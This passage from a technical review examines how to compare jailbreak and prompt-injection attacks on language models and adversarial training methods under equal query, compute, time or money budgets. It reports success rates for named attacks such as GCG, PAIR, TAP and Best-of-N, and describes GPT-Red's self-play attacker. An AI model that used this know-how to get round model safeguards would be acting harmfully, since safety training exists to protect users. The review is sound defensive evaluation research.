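CAT's attacks slightly shift the embeddings of existing tokens, whereas those of Chen and colleagues added new embeddings. Sheshadri and colleagues tuned the size limit of their perturbations in every experiment and used ordinary conversations to protect the model's usefulness. This kind of training may need both steps, so six untuned settings are a weak test of it.

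Resisting prompt injection may also be harder than resisting jailbreaks. A model can resist many jailbreaks by learning to refuse a topic, but under prompt injection it has to continue the user's task and decide which text to obey. Small shifts in the embeddings may be a poor substitute for a newly written, plausible instruction. The password task of He and colleagues fits this explanation, since latent training failed when the attacker wrote much of the text. The results against PAIR do not fit it well, because PAIR also rewrites prompts freely and continuous training still protected against it.

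The loss and the choice of test are the easiest explanations to check. A researcher could train with embedding attacks and the SecPO loss, then run the genetic search. This would require fairly little compute, since ten gradient steps take about 20 passes through the model, while the text search generates 240 full answers per example.

### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

The attacker in SecPO's search does not improve, because it starts each example with the same weights and only a short record of recent attempts. Reinforcement learning instead updates the attacker's weights whenever an attack succeeds, so a success on one example helps with the next.

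Chen and colleagues describe this approach as almost infeasible outside the leading AI companies, because the attacker has to keep learning as the target model changes. Their own tests suggest that the number of queries is not the obstacle. PISmith trained a 4-billion-parameter attacker on 100 examples for ten epochs, with 15 attempts per example in each epoch, which took 15,000 answers from the target. With ten attempts per example, the trained attacker succeeded on 95.1% of examples against the Meta-SecAlign version of Llama, a higher rate than the genetic search reached with up to 800 attempts.

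Retraining such an attacker before each of SecPO's 75 updates would take about 1.1 million target answers, and ten attempts on each training example would add about 190,000. The total is less than a third of the 4.6 million answers that the search needed. However, the developer would also have to update the attacker's weights throughout, which takes GPUs and memory that a purchased attacker model does not need. A trained attacker can also stop finding successful attacks, as PISmith nearly did against the SecPO model, succeeding on only 7.0% of examples.

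Academic results have been modest so far. According to Chen and colleagues, ARLAS, a method that trains an attacker and an agent together, improved security on AgentDojo by only about 1%, even against fixed attacks.

In the largest published example, OpenAI trained GPT-Red, an attacker based on GPT-5.5, with about as much computation as it used for the reinforcement learning of its recent GPT-5 models. Anthropic and Google also train models to resist prompt injection, but Chen and colleagues note that production-scale recipes for such training remain proprietary.

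GPT-Red learned through self-play, in which an attacker and a defender train at the same time. The attacker receives a goal and a place to put its text, such as one search result. It can try versions on the defender before submitting a final one. The attacker receives a reward if the final version works and stays within the rules, and the defender receives one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task. Only the final attempt counts toward these rewards, so the defender does not train on its answers to the earlier ones.

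OpenAI ran a smaller experiment to test whether training the attacker helps. It trained defenders against a fixed attacker, a fixed attacker that could query the defender, and an attacker trained by self-play. The defender trained by self-play improved fastest and ended up the most robust. SecPO lacks this comparison. However, OpenAI did not equalize total computation across the three methods, so some of the gain may come from the extra training.

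In self-play with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks, which would leave the defender exposed to other attacks. OpenAI therefore trained GPT-Red against many models with different weaknesses. This takes more computation, but GPT-Red can then produce varied examples for later models without a new search from scratch.

OpenAI also found that, with the same number of queries, a fixed attacker succeeded more often when it saw the results of its earlier attempts than when it made independent attempts, and that the gap grew with the query budget. Using earlier results means running the attempts one after another, which takes longer.

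OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. On the held-out attacks and tasks, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attempts. In a separate exercise with new scenarios, GPT-Red succeeded on fewer than 4% of attempts against GPT-5.6.

Because GPT-Red also supplied the training attacks, that last figure could overstate the model's robustness to other attackers. GPT-5.6 resisted every attack in a collection written by people, after OpenAI corrected one grading error. But those people wrote the attacks against older models and had no chance to adapt to GPT-5.6.

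## How to compare attacks under a limited budget

OpenAI reports that fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6. Genetic search succeeded on 12% of examples against the SecPO version of Llama, with up to 800 attempts on each example. These figures are not comparable, because each additional attempt gives an attack another chance to succeed on the same example. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 4% chance per attempt would succeed at least once in 20 attempts on 56% of examples. To compare attacks fairly, evaluators need to settle what each attack may change, how many attempts it gets, what counts toward its budget and who decides whether it succeeded.

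### Fix the search space

An attack that can make more kinds of changes will usually succeed more often, whatever its search algorithm. Yoo and colleagues criticised several papers for ignoring this, including Jin and colleagues' comparison of TextFooler with the genetic attack. In a more severe case, another team claimed to beat the genetic attack with a search that did not have to preserve the text's meaning.

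Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, repeated the comparison between TextFooler and the genetic attack under the same constraints for both. They attacked BERT on 1,000 short film reviews, first with TextFooler's constraints and then with stricter ones. These required a similarity of at least 0.9 between each word and its replacement and 0.98 between the original and altered texts, and rejected changes that introduced grammatical errors. The table gives the success rate, followed by the average number of queries.

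| Constraints | TextFooler's search | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | 91.1% (77) | 95.0% (3,226) |
| Stricter | 10.6% (27) | 12.0% (4,432) |

Under the same constraints, the genetic search succeeded slightly more often than TextFooler's search, so TextFooler's published lead came from its looser constraints. Changing the search altered the success rate by at most four percentage points, while changing the constraints altered it by more than 80 points. A developer would still prefer TextFooler's search for training, because the genetic search made 42 times as many queries under the looser constraints and 164 times as many under the stricter ones.

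The stricter thresholds came from human ratings. When people rated how well examples preserved the original meaning on a scale from 1 to 5, TextFooler's original examples averaged 3.3 and the genetic attack's averaged 2.7. Under the stricter constraints, examples from both searches averaged about 4.1. Relaxing one threshold can be mistaken for a large improvement in search. When Morris and colleagues removed only the word-similarity rule from the strict version, its success rate rose from 10.6% to 52.9%.

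A shared constraint is fair only if each attack can account for it while searching. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov et al., 2025) tested five attacks on ten chat models with a filter that accepts 99.9% of ordinary text but rejects prompts containing very unusual token sequences. This table shows average success rates for three of the attacks, including PRS, which is based on random search.

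| Attack | No filter | Filter applied to finished prompts | Filter applied during the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 0% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 1% | 24% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% | 13% |

PAIR looks strongest if the filter only checks finished prompts, because PAIR writes fluent text by default. When PRS and GCG search for prompts that pass the filter, both beat PAIR again.

### Report success at every budget

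*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 jailbreak attacks at equal numbers of calls to the target model, up to 100 per harmful request. Against Llama 3.1 8B, TAP succeeded on 60.5% of requests within five calls, compared with 43.5% for Best-of-N. Within 100 calls, Best-of-N succeeded on 96.0% and TAP on 91.5%. Reporting only one of these budgets could therefore make either attack look stronger.

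The order of the attacks also changed when He and colleagues averaged results over five target models, using 100 requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark. ReNeLLM and Rainbow Teaming, like TAP and PAIR, use an attacker model to write prompts.

| Target calls allowed | ReNeLLM | TAP | Best-of-N | Rainbow Teaming | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.4% | 16.4% | 9.2% | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 83.8% | 36.4% | 27.2% | 24.4% | 29.8% |
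| 10 | 92.4% | 45.2% | 38.4% | 33.4% | 36.8% |
| 30 | 97.8% | 59.6% | 59.6% | 55.0% | 43.0% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 71.6% | 78.6% | 77.2% | 54.4% |

Only ReNeLLM's rank does not depend on the budget. PAIR came last of the eight attacks in the full ranking with a budget of one call, third with five and sixth with 100.

A success-budget curve shows all of this at once. Drawing one takes no extra queries if the attack searches the same way at every budget. The researcher runs each search up to the largest budget and records the query at which it first succeeded. The success rate at budget B is the share of searches that succeeded by query B.

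Some curves end early because the attack runs out of prompts to try. CodeAttack, for example, has eight fixed templates, so a budget of more than eight calls doesn't improve its results. Its first template alone succeeded on 62% of requests against Llama 3.1 8B, and the attack stayed ahead of PAIR and Best-of-N for the first ten calls.

The useful range of budgets depends on the target model. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) found that doubling the budget from 10 to 20 attempts gained very little against Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 70B, while more robust models took more attempts to break. A comparison that stops at ten attempts may therefore show nearly the full strength of an attack on one model but understate it on another.

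Some researchers combine success and the number of queries into one score. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes giving full credit for a success on the first query and less for a later one, with a discount that grows with the square of the number of extra queries. This score distinguishes quick attacks from slow ones, but it fixes in advance how much each extra query counts against a success. It also gives every failure zero, whether the search stopped after three queries or used its whole budget. For training, the difference between those failures can matter more than the speed of the successes.

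### Count the failed searches

Suppose half of an attack's searches succeed after 10 queries and the other half fail at a limit of 1,000. There are three ways to report the average:

| Average | Calculation | Queries | What it tells us |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per successful search | 10 | 10 | How quickly the attack works when it works |
| Per search | (10 + 1,000) / 2 | 505 | How many queries a test on a given number of examples will take |
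| Per adversarial example | 505 / 0.5 | 1,010 | How many queries it takes to obtain each adversarial example |

A developer who needs 4,000 adversarial examples for an epoch should plan for about four million queries, not 40,000. *TRACE* (2026) calculates the average budget per successful jailbreak by dividing the average budget spent per request by the success rate. The number of requests cancels out, so results from test sets of different sizes can be compared, although small sets give noisier estimates.

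The choice of average can reverse a ranking. He and colleagues report average calls per search, charging every failed search the full 100. The other two averages follow from these figures and the success rates. Here are the results for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on 200 requests from HarmBench:

| Attack | Success rate | Calls per successful search | Calls per search | Calls per success, with failures |
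|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 30.5% | 30 | 79 | 258 |
| TAP | 22.5% | 36 | 86 | 381 |
| Best-of-N | 71.0% | 45 | 61 | 86 |

Best-of-N needs far fewer calls per success than the other attacks, because it succeeds on many requests where they use all 100 calls and fail. It looks slowest if we count only successful searches, since that leaves out the calls spent on failed ones.

All three averages can be calculated from the success-budget curve. A search makes its next query only if all its earlier queries have failed, so

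average queries per search at budget B = (1 − s₀) + (1 − s₁) + … + (1 − s at B − 1),

where s₀ is zero and each later s is the success rate after that many queries. In the example above, the first ten terms are 1 and the next 990 are 0.5, which gives 10 + 495 = 505.

Dividing this sum by the success rate at B gives the queries per adversarial example for each budget B, which can help a developer choose a limit. In the example, stopping at 10 queries instead of 1,000 reduces the queries per adversarial example from 1,010 to 20 and leaves the success rate at 50%. On a real curve, a lower limit loses some successes, probably on the texts that are hardest to attack, so the limit with the fewest queries per adversarial example does not always give the best training data.

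### Target calls as the unit

The examples so far give every query the same weight. He et al. defend calls to the target model as the main unit because every black-box attack makes them, whereas only some use an attacker model, a judge or gradients. Anyone can count the calls, even when the provider keeps the model's size secret. Calls are also scarce for outside attackers, since providers limit request rates and may suspend accounts that send many adversarial prompts.

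The Fair-ASR protocol counts every answer the target generates. Refusals, blocked answers and warm-up queries all count, and ten answers returned in one batch count as ten calls. For each budget, it reports the success rate, the average number of calls per search and a harmfulness score from 0 to 1. It reports calls to the attacker model separately.

Simple attacks did well under these rules. With 100 calls and no attacker model, Best-of-N averaged 81.3% over the five targets on HarmBench. CodeAttack's eight templates reached 90.7%. ReNeLLM was the only attack with an attacker model to beat Best-of-N, averaging 98.7% with only 3.9 target calls per search.

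ReNeLLM's advantage is smaller when attacker calls are counted too. The next table shows the smallest target-call budget at which each attack reached a given success rate against Llama 3.1 8B, and the average number of attacker calls it made within that budget.

| Attack | Target calls for 60% | Attacker calls for 60% | Target calls for 90% | Attacker calls for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 1 | 17.5 | 4 | 30.3 |
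| TAP | 8 | 16.6 | 89 | 58.5 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 11 | 7.5 | 82 | 20.0 |
| PAIR | 13 | 7.1 | Not reached | – |

The attacker model had 7 billion parameters and the target 8 billion, so one attacker call takes about as much computation as one target call on texts of similar length. Counting only target calls therefore leaves out most of ReNeLLM's computation. ReNeLLM also runs a separate filter on its prompts, which is not included in the count of attacker calls or target calls.

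Counting attacker calls can reveal wasted work. He et al. tested their attack, ReCode, with and without a filtering step taken from ReNeLLM. Removing the step reduced attacker calls from 19.0 to 7.0 per request, while the success rate within 20 target calls rose from 77.6% to 81.0%. Counting only target calls would have missed most of this improvement.

The case for counting target calls is weaker in adversarial training. Developers do not face rate limits or suspended accounts on their own models, and they know how large those models are. They mainly need to know how much computation or time the whole search takes.

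### Computation as the unit

Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that a limit on queries treats very different amounts of work as equal. They borrow the idea of a work factor from computer security, where experts rate a system by the effort needed to break it. Their unit is the FLOP, which does not depend on the hardware or the batch size and lets them add up the work of different models:

FLOPs per step = target's answer + judge's check + attacker's rewriting + testing of candidate prompts.

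JailBroken, which applies a random template at each step, has only the first two terms. PAIR adds the third and GCG the fourth. A risk-compute curve plots the success rate against the average FLOPs per request.

They summarise each curve with two measures. C@0.5 is the average computation per request at the point where the attack has succeeded on half the requests, including the computation spent on requests where it has not yet succeeded. Average efficiency is how much success the attacker gains per unit of computation. The table shows success rates on HarmBench after ten steps, averaged over ten seeds, with C@0.5 in brackets in units of 10¹² FLOPs. Tulu 3 is a model based on Llama 3.1 8B, with a version available from each stage of its training.

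| Target model | GCG | PAIR | JailBroken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, base model | 100% (59) | 100% (11) | 100% (9) |
| Tulu 3, after fine-tuning on example answers | 31% (not reached) | 42% (not reached) | 50% (52) |
| Tulu 3, after preference training | 52% (521) | 75% (80) | 67% (41) |
| Tulu 3, after reinforcement learning | 54% (504) | 79% (72) | 90% (26) |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 99% (20) | 99% (16) | 99% (8) |
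| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 73% (400) | 97% (39) | 94% (23) |

All three attacks have the same success rate against the base model, but GCG needs about six times as much computation as JailBroken to reach 50% success. The later stages of training made Tulu 3 easier to attack than it was after fine-tuning.

Safety training can make a model more robust to one attack and less robust to another. In a separate test on Qwen3 4B, reinforcement learning for safety lowered PAIR's success rate from 98% to 75% but raised GCG's from 36% to 67%. Against PAIR, the safety-trained model was less robust than the original when the attacker had little computation, but more robust when the attacker had more. The computation needed to reach a 50% success rate also varied by a factor of about five between kinds of harmful request.

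FLOP counts can also mislead when the models differ in size. GCG needed 20 times as much computation to reach 50% against the larger Qwen 2.5 model as against the smaller one. The larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, so each pass through it takes about 15 times as much computation. Much of the increase would therefore appear even if GCG needed the same number of steps for both models, though Ehghaghi and colleagues take it as a sign of robustness.

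For JailBroken, the increase was only 2.8-fold, partly because the same 8-billion-parameter judge checks the answers of both models. A smaller judge would lower both totals and increase the ratio between them. Reporting separate figures for the target, the attacker and the judge would avoid this problem.

The summary measures have weaknesses too, so the curve itself is a safer basis for comparison. C@0.5 can't distinguish GCG from PAIR on the fine-tuned Tulu 3, because neither reached 50%, although PAIR's average efficiency was seven times GCG's. To calculate average efficiency, the paper divides the area under the curve by the largest amount of computation. This should give an average success rate without units, yet the published values are in success per 10¹² FLOPs.

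### Time, money and using several units

A developer can judge most directly whether a search fits into a training run by measuring it in seconds or GPU-hours. These measures include waiting between rounds, idle hardware and slow similarity checks, which FLOP counts leave out. But they also depend on the GPU and the code. Boreiko and colleagues found that one attack, BEAST, normally stops after one minute, so faster hardware would give it a larger search. They therefore replaced the time limit with a fixed number of steps.

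Money is a useful measure of a search's budget when the search uses paid calls from several providers, as SecPO's does. A single total can cover rented GPUs and paid attacker and judge calls, but prices change quickly. Publishing the number of calls and tokens lets other developers recalculate the cost later.

| Unit | Most useful for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Target calls | Attacks on a model behind an API | Work by other models, gradients, text length |
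| FLOPs | Comparing methods across different hardware | Rate limits, memory limits, waiting between rounds |
| Seconds or GPU-hours | Planning a training run on known hardware | Differences in hardware and code |
| Money | Searches that use several paid services | Later price changes |

The choice of unit matters only when it changes which attack does best, as it does for ReNeLLM and PAIR. In that case, researchers should report the results in each relevant unit and state which resource is limited. A developer with spare GPUs but a small budget for API calls might choose a different attack from a developer with few GPUs and a large API budget.

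### Include the work done before the search

All these units can miss work done earlier. Boreiko and colleagues point out that an attack that looks up ready-made jailbreaks in a table would appear to take no FLOPs. PRS has a milder form of this problem. It had the best combination of success rate and FLOPs in their comparison, but it starts from a prepared template and suffix, and the total does not include the work of finding them. Boreiko and colleagues also expect prepared prompts to stop working once developers train newer models to resist them.

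Fair-ASR has a similar gap. AutoDAN-Turbo first explores possible strategies, and Fair-ASR counts the target calls that attack makes in its warm-up rounds. But Fair-ASR does not count the human work of writing CodeAttack's templates, a limitation that He and colleagues acknowledge.

A comparison can spread such costs over the examples that benefit from them:

full cost per adversarial example = search cost, with failures + set-up cost / number of adversarial examples.

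Yu and colleagues' substitution table saves queries if it is used for a large enough evaluation, but not if the developer rebuilds it before every training epoch.

### Tune each attack for its budget

An attack designed for a large budget may use a small one inefficiently. For example, a genetic search with a population of 60 texts may use up a budget of 200 queries before it finishes its first generation. A smaller population might do better, in which case cutting off the larger search's curve at 200 queries would underestimate what the attack can do with that budget.

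In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show that the number of answers each attack is allowed can change which one succeeds more often. On Vicuna 7B, an open-weight chat model, they compared DeepInception, which uses a fixed template, with an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request. With its original settings, DeepInception got one answer per request and succeeded on 32% of requests, while the rewriting attack could get up to 25 answers and succeeded on 64%. When each attack could get at most five answers per request, DeepInception succeeded on 66% and the rewriting attack on 16%.

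The second comparison was fairer in the number of answers, but it also changed how the rewriting attack searched. The attack originally ran five separate searches with up to five revisions each, but in the new test it ran only one of these searches. Five searches with one revision each would have used the same number of answers and might have done better. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot separate the effect of the budget from that of the search structure.

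Benchmarks that hold everything constant except the budget have a similar weakness. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 attacks on ten models with the same requests and judge. But each attack kept the default settings from its own paper, so attacks with larger default budgets had more chances to succeed.

They also measured how closely new implementations matched published results. The average difference was close to zero, but individual success rates ranged from 16 percentage points below the published figure to 20 points above it. Small differences between two papers may therefore come from the code. The choice of attacker model can matter as much. In Fair-ASR, AutoDAN's average success rate on HarmBench rose from 27.7% to 49.0% when He and colleagues replaced one 7-billion-parameter attacker model with another.

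Researchers should tune every attack with similar effort, on examples not used in the final test. For adversarial training, they should count the queries used for tuning as part of the set-up.

### Measure the uncertainty

Many comparisons use too few examples to rank attacks precisely. For a success rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points with 50 examples, 7 points with 200 and 3 points with 1,000.

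TAP's lead over Best-of-N at five calls was 17 points, or 34 of 200 requests, which is unlikely to be chance. Best-of-N's lead at 100 calls was 4.5 points, or nine requests, with a 95% interval from about zero to nine points if we treat the two sets of searches as independent. The averages over five models support the reversal, but it does not hold for every target. Against GPT-4o, TAP still led after 100 calls, at 85.0% compared with 54.5%.

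Testing both attacks on the same examples makes the comparison more precise, because the researcher can look at the examples on which only one attack succeeded. A comparison of randomised searches also needs to measure how much the results depend on the choice of requests and how much they vary between runs. He et al. resampled their requests 2,000 times and redrew the curves, which measures only the effect of the choice of requests. Ehghaghi et al. ran each attack with ten seeds, which measures the variation between runs.

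### Judge errors grow with the budget

If a judge wrongly labels a harmless answer as harmful with probability f, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in K answers is

1 − (1 − f)ᴷ.

With an error rate of 0.1%, a search that collects 800 answers has a 55% chance of at least one false success, even if the model never gives a harmful answer.

| Error rate per answer | 10 answers | 100 answers | 800 answers |
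|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 55% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 4% | 34% | 98% | Nearly 100% |

Published judges are not accurate enough to rule this out. Boreiko and colleagues labelled 2,000 answers by hand and found that HarmBench's judge classified 4% of the unsuccessful answers as successful. JailbreakBench's judge did so for 3%, but it missed 42% of the real successes. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) reports false-positive rates separately because overall accuracy can hide errors that inflate the success rate.

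In practice, however, errors are not independent, because judges are more likely to misclassify rambling or ambiguous answers than plain refusals. In Fair-ASR, the judge found no successes in Rainbow Teaming's 200 searches against gpt-oss-120b on HarmBench. If every search used all 100 of its calls, a uniform error rate of 0.1% would have produced about 20 false positives. Researchers can therefore treat the formula as a warning, but they can't use it to correct their results by subtraction.

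Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times each, without any attack. The measured success rate depended on how they judged the answers. It was 100% when they counted every answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success, 80% with a trained classifier, and 50% with a language model given detailed scoring instructions. An informal check by hand put the rate at about 42%.

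With one answer per request, all three automated methods had scored 0%. Repeated sampling therefore produced real successes as well as false ones. An attack that needs 100 calls should be compared with 100 unmodified requests. Otherwise, successes that come from repeating the request will be attributed to the attack.

The judge can also change which attack looks best. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into less common languages. It ranked first of eight attacks, with a 96.0% success rate, when they counted answers without refusal phrases as successes, but last, at 2.7%, when they used the detailed scoring instructions. In one set of 50 answers, 31 only translated the request back into English.

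Running the judge more than once helps if its errors are random. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a jailbreak only if several independent verdicts all rate it harmful. If each verdict had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of three wrong verdicts would be one in a million. But repetition does not help when the judge consistently misclassifies a certain kind of answer. A search that uses the judge's scores as feedback may even learn to produce such answers.

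A stronger check is to generate a new answer to the final prompt and evaluate it with a judge that did not guide the search. SecPO does part of this by checking one final answer nine times. With a single new answer, the judge has one chance to make a mistake instead of hundreds. The check is also harder to pass, because a prompt that works only occasionally will often fail.

Attacks on text classifiers have a related problem. Each candidate has some chance of passing the similarity checks even though its correct label has changed. A search that tests more candidates is more likely to find such a text, and the developer would then train the model on a wrong label.

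### A short protocol

1. Write down the allowed changes and constraints, and build them into every search.
2. Tune each attack on separate examples for a small, a medium and a large budget.
3. Run the attacks on the same examples and the same model weights, with several seeds. Include a simple baseline with the same budget, such as random substitutions for a classifier or unmodified requests for a chat model.
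4. For every search, record when it first succeeded or that it failed, along with all model calls, tokens, rounds and running time.
5. Check the successes with a separate judge. Have people label a sample, including successes that came late in the search.
6. Plot success against budget with confidence intervals, and give the cost per adversarial example at several budgets. List set-up costs separately.
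7. To choose an attack for training, use the resource that limits the training run as the main unit. Repeat the comparison on a partly trained model, since the ranking may change during training.

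## How to compare adversarial training methods when the search budget counts

Researchers can compare attacks by running them against the same weights. But each training method produces its own weights, so a difference in robustness can come from data, training time or luck rather than the method. If a thorough search gives a more robust model but makes training take five times as long, we also need to know how robust a model the faster method would produce in the same time.

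### What has to be equal

A fair comparison gives every method the same training data, the same starting weights, a similar number of tuning runs and the same total computation:

total computation = weight updates + searches, including failures + other models + set-up.

In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) controlled many of these factors for image classifiers. They rewrote more than twenty fast training methods in one codebase and used each to train the same network for 100 epochs without extra data. The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results, averaged over three runs. AutoAttack is a standard set of strong attacks, and NuAT and LIET are newer fast methods.

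| Training method | Accuracy under 10-step PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 48.4% | 44.3% | 116 |
| PGD with weight averaging | 55.1% | 50.5% | 117 |
| NuAT | 55.3% | 50.1% | 49 |
| LIET | 56.7% | 50.0% | 43 |
| Free | 49.3% | 44.3% | 33 |
| Single step with random start | 49.2% | 43.1% | 32 |

Weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the weights during training, raised PGD's accuracy under AutoAttack by six points and took 1% more time. NuAT and LIET, which also use weight averaging, beat plain PGD by more than five points but score slightly lower than PGD with weight averaging.

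Pan and Yao trained with PGD and NuAT for the same number of epochs, so PGD had more than twice as much training time. To equalize training time, they could train with PGD for about 42 epochs or with NuAT for about 239. They would also have to adjust the learning-rate schedule to the new number of epochs, since a schedule designed for 100 epochs would put the shorter run at a disadvantage.

*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) shows how to choose a baseline by measured time. Its method takes 12.7 seconds per epoch on a dataset of handwritten digits, about a ninth as long as training against 40-step PGD. The paper also compares it with three-step PGD, which is more useful for a developer with a fixed budget because three-step PGD should take a similar time, 13.4 seconds.

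Two methods can take the same clock time but use different amounts of hardware. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces PATCHER, a defence for language models whose weights are public. Running PATCHER's attack and training at the same time on separate GPUs cut the run from 2.25 hours to 1.55, but raised total memory use from 44 GB to 91 GB. Researchers should therefore report GPU-hours as well as clock time.

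Results also vary between runs. For single-step training with a random start, accuracy under AutoAttack had a standard deviation of 5.3 points over the three runs, so a single run of each method could easily have ranked the methods in the wrong order.

### Many short searches or a few long ones

Even with the total fixed, a developer has to decide how to divide it:

total queries = number of searches × average queries per search.

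Suppose a developer has 2 million queries for training BERT on 20,000 IMDB reviews. The experiment could compare three ways of spending them:

| Version | Searches | Query limit | What one search can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 20,000 | 100 | 5 words, with 20 substitutes each |
| Medium | 5,000 | 400 | 20 words, with 20 substitutes each |
| Long | 1,000 | 2,000 | About 21 words, keeping the 5 best texts after each |

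All three versions rank the words by gradient. Deletion ranking would take about 215 queries on an average IMDB review, more than twice the short version's limit.

The long version needs a different search algorithm to use its budget. If the attack may change at most 10% of the words, as in A2T, a search that goes through the ranking once finishes after about 420 queries, so a limit of 2,000 would have no effect. A beam search that keeps five texts at each step uses 20 queries for the first word and 100 for each later one, or about 2,000 for 21 words.

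The developer trains for four epochs and runs a quarter of the searches before each epoch, so that the attacks use recent weights. When searches succeed early, the developer uses the leftover queries to attack more reviews, until all 2 million queries are used. Every version makes the same number of weight updates. The developer has to tune the share of adversarial examples in the training data separately for each version, because the long searches produce far fewer examples and the model could memorise them if they appeared too often.

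Suppose 30% of searches succeed within 100 queries and 45% within 2,000. If every search uses its full limit, 2 million queries produce 6,000 adversarial examples with the 100-query limit and 450 with the 2,000-query limit. About 300 of those 450 come from reviews that a 100-query search could also have attacked successfully. By choosing the longer search, the developer would therefore give up 5,700 easy examples to gain 150 hard ones.

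After training, the developer attacks all three models with up to 100, 400, 2,000 and 10,000 queries per review, using the training searches and at least one attack that none of the models trained on. Several outcomes are possible:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Short searches give the best model at every test budget | Having many examples matters more than having hard ones |
| Short searches look best at 100 queries, long searches at 10,000 | Short searches remove the easy mistakes and leave the hard ones |
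| Long searches look best only against their own search algorithm | The model has adapted to that algorithm |
| The medium version is best throughout | Short searches miss too much, and long searches produce too few examples |
| All three are about equal | The division matters little, so the developer can choose the fastest version |

The best division may also change as the model becomes more robust. A fourth version could keep the same total search budget but start with short searches and lengthen them in later epochs. Howe and colleagues lengthened their searches this way because an attack of fixed strength hardly ever succeeded late in training.

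### Baselines that use the same computation

To find out whether searching was worthwhile at all, the developer has to compare the three versions with other uses of the same computation, not just with each other.

A weight update on one review takes about as much computation as three queries, so four epochs on 20,000 reviews take as much as 240,000 queries. The 2 million search queries therefore use more than eight times as much computation as the training itself. The same total would pay for:

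- about 37 epochs of ordinary training;
- four epochs of training with 667,000 randomly altered reviews added, or about eight per review in each epoch, without any queries;
- a single round of attacks on the starting model, using all 2 million queries before training begins.

Ordinary training would probably stop helping long before epoch 37, so the developer should keep the best epoch or put the computation into a larger model. Random alterations are a harder baseline to beat. In Ivgi and Berant's experiments, eight random alterations per text gave about half the gain of best-first search on IMDB. If the searches cannot beat this baseline, they use eight times the computation of training with no added benefit.

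The single round of attacks tests whether adversarial examples need to be kept up to date as a model trains. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) made this comparison with logistic regression, a very simple classifier. One model trained on the clean data plus ten altered copies, which PGD had made against an ordinary model. Another trained on PGD examples made against its current weights. Fresh attacks on the finished models, at the larger of two perturbation limits, succeeded on 32.2% of examples against the first model and 1.6% against the second. The first model did worse despite having plenty of adversarial examples because they had been made against a different model.

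### Experiments that vary the search budget

PATCHER's experiments vary the length of the training-time attack. The attacker here has the model's weights and fine-tunes them on harmful examples, so the attack changes the weights instead of an input. PATCHER simulates this by fine-tuning a copy of the model for 300 steps and recording how much each weight changed. It then adds these changes to the model's weights during training, so the model learns to answer safely despite them. It reuses each simulated attack for 1,000 weight updates.

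With 50 attack steps, a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters gained little protection. Robustness improved quickly up to 300 steps and more slowly after that. The researchers also varied how long they reused each attack. The next table shows how often the model gave harmful answers to three sets of harmful requests after malicious fine-tuning. The second column assumes 300 steps per attack.

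| Updates per attack | Attack steps per update | AdvBench | BeaverTails | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 18.2% | 18.1% | 26.5% |
| 500 | 0.6 | 11.0% | 12.5% | 18.8% |
| 200 | 1.5 | 8.8% | 13.9% | 16.6% |

Doubling the attack steps per update from 0.3 to 0.6 helped on all three sets. Increasing them further to 1.5 changed little, so a developer could have used that extra computation elsewhere.

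Training time alone does not explain PATCHER's results. PATCHER took 2.25 hours to train, and its model gave harmful answers to 18% of the AdvBench requests. Two earlier defences, TAR and Booster, took longer (2.5 and 3.3 hours), but their models gave harmful answers to 91% and 57%. Ordinary safety training took one hour and resulted in a rate of 56%, but an equal-time comparison would let it run more than twice as long.

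For images, *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (2025) reports that adversarial training can perform about as well using 30% of the original attack budget. Its attack divides computation unevenly among the network's layers and the attack steps, instead of running every layer in full at every step. The natural baseline is ordinary PGD with three steps instead of ten, which takes about the same computation.

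These experiments vary how much the developer searches per weight update. They do not show how to divide a fixed total budget between more examples and longer searches, and extra searching may help attacks on weights or pixels more or less than it helps searches over words.

### How attack and defence scale

Howe and colleagues studied what happens when both attacker and defender use more computation. The final version of their study, from 2025, covers ten Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. Most of the tasks were classification tasks, such as detecting spam or judging which of two chatbot conversations was less harmful, so success was easy to check and even the smallest models could be tested.

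Computation was measured by counting the forward and backward passes in each attack and training round and converting them to FLOPs with the usual estimates. The developer's total includes the weight updates and the search for adversarial examples. The attacker's figure is the average computation for one input.

They then divided both totals by the computation used to pretrain the model. All the Pythia models trained on 300 billion tokens, so pretraining took about

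6 × parameters × 300 billion FLOPs.

The compute needed for an attack step, like that for pretraining, grows in proportion to the number of parameters. A given number of steps therefore uses the same fraction of pretraining compute for every Pythia model, which allows comparison across model sizes.

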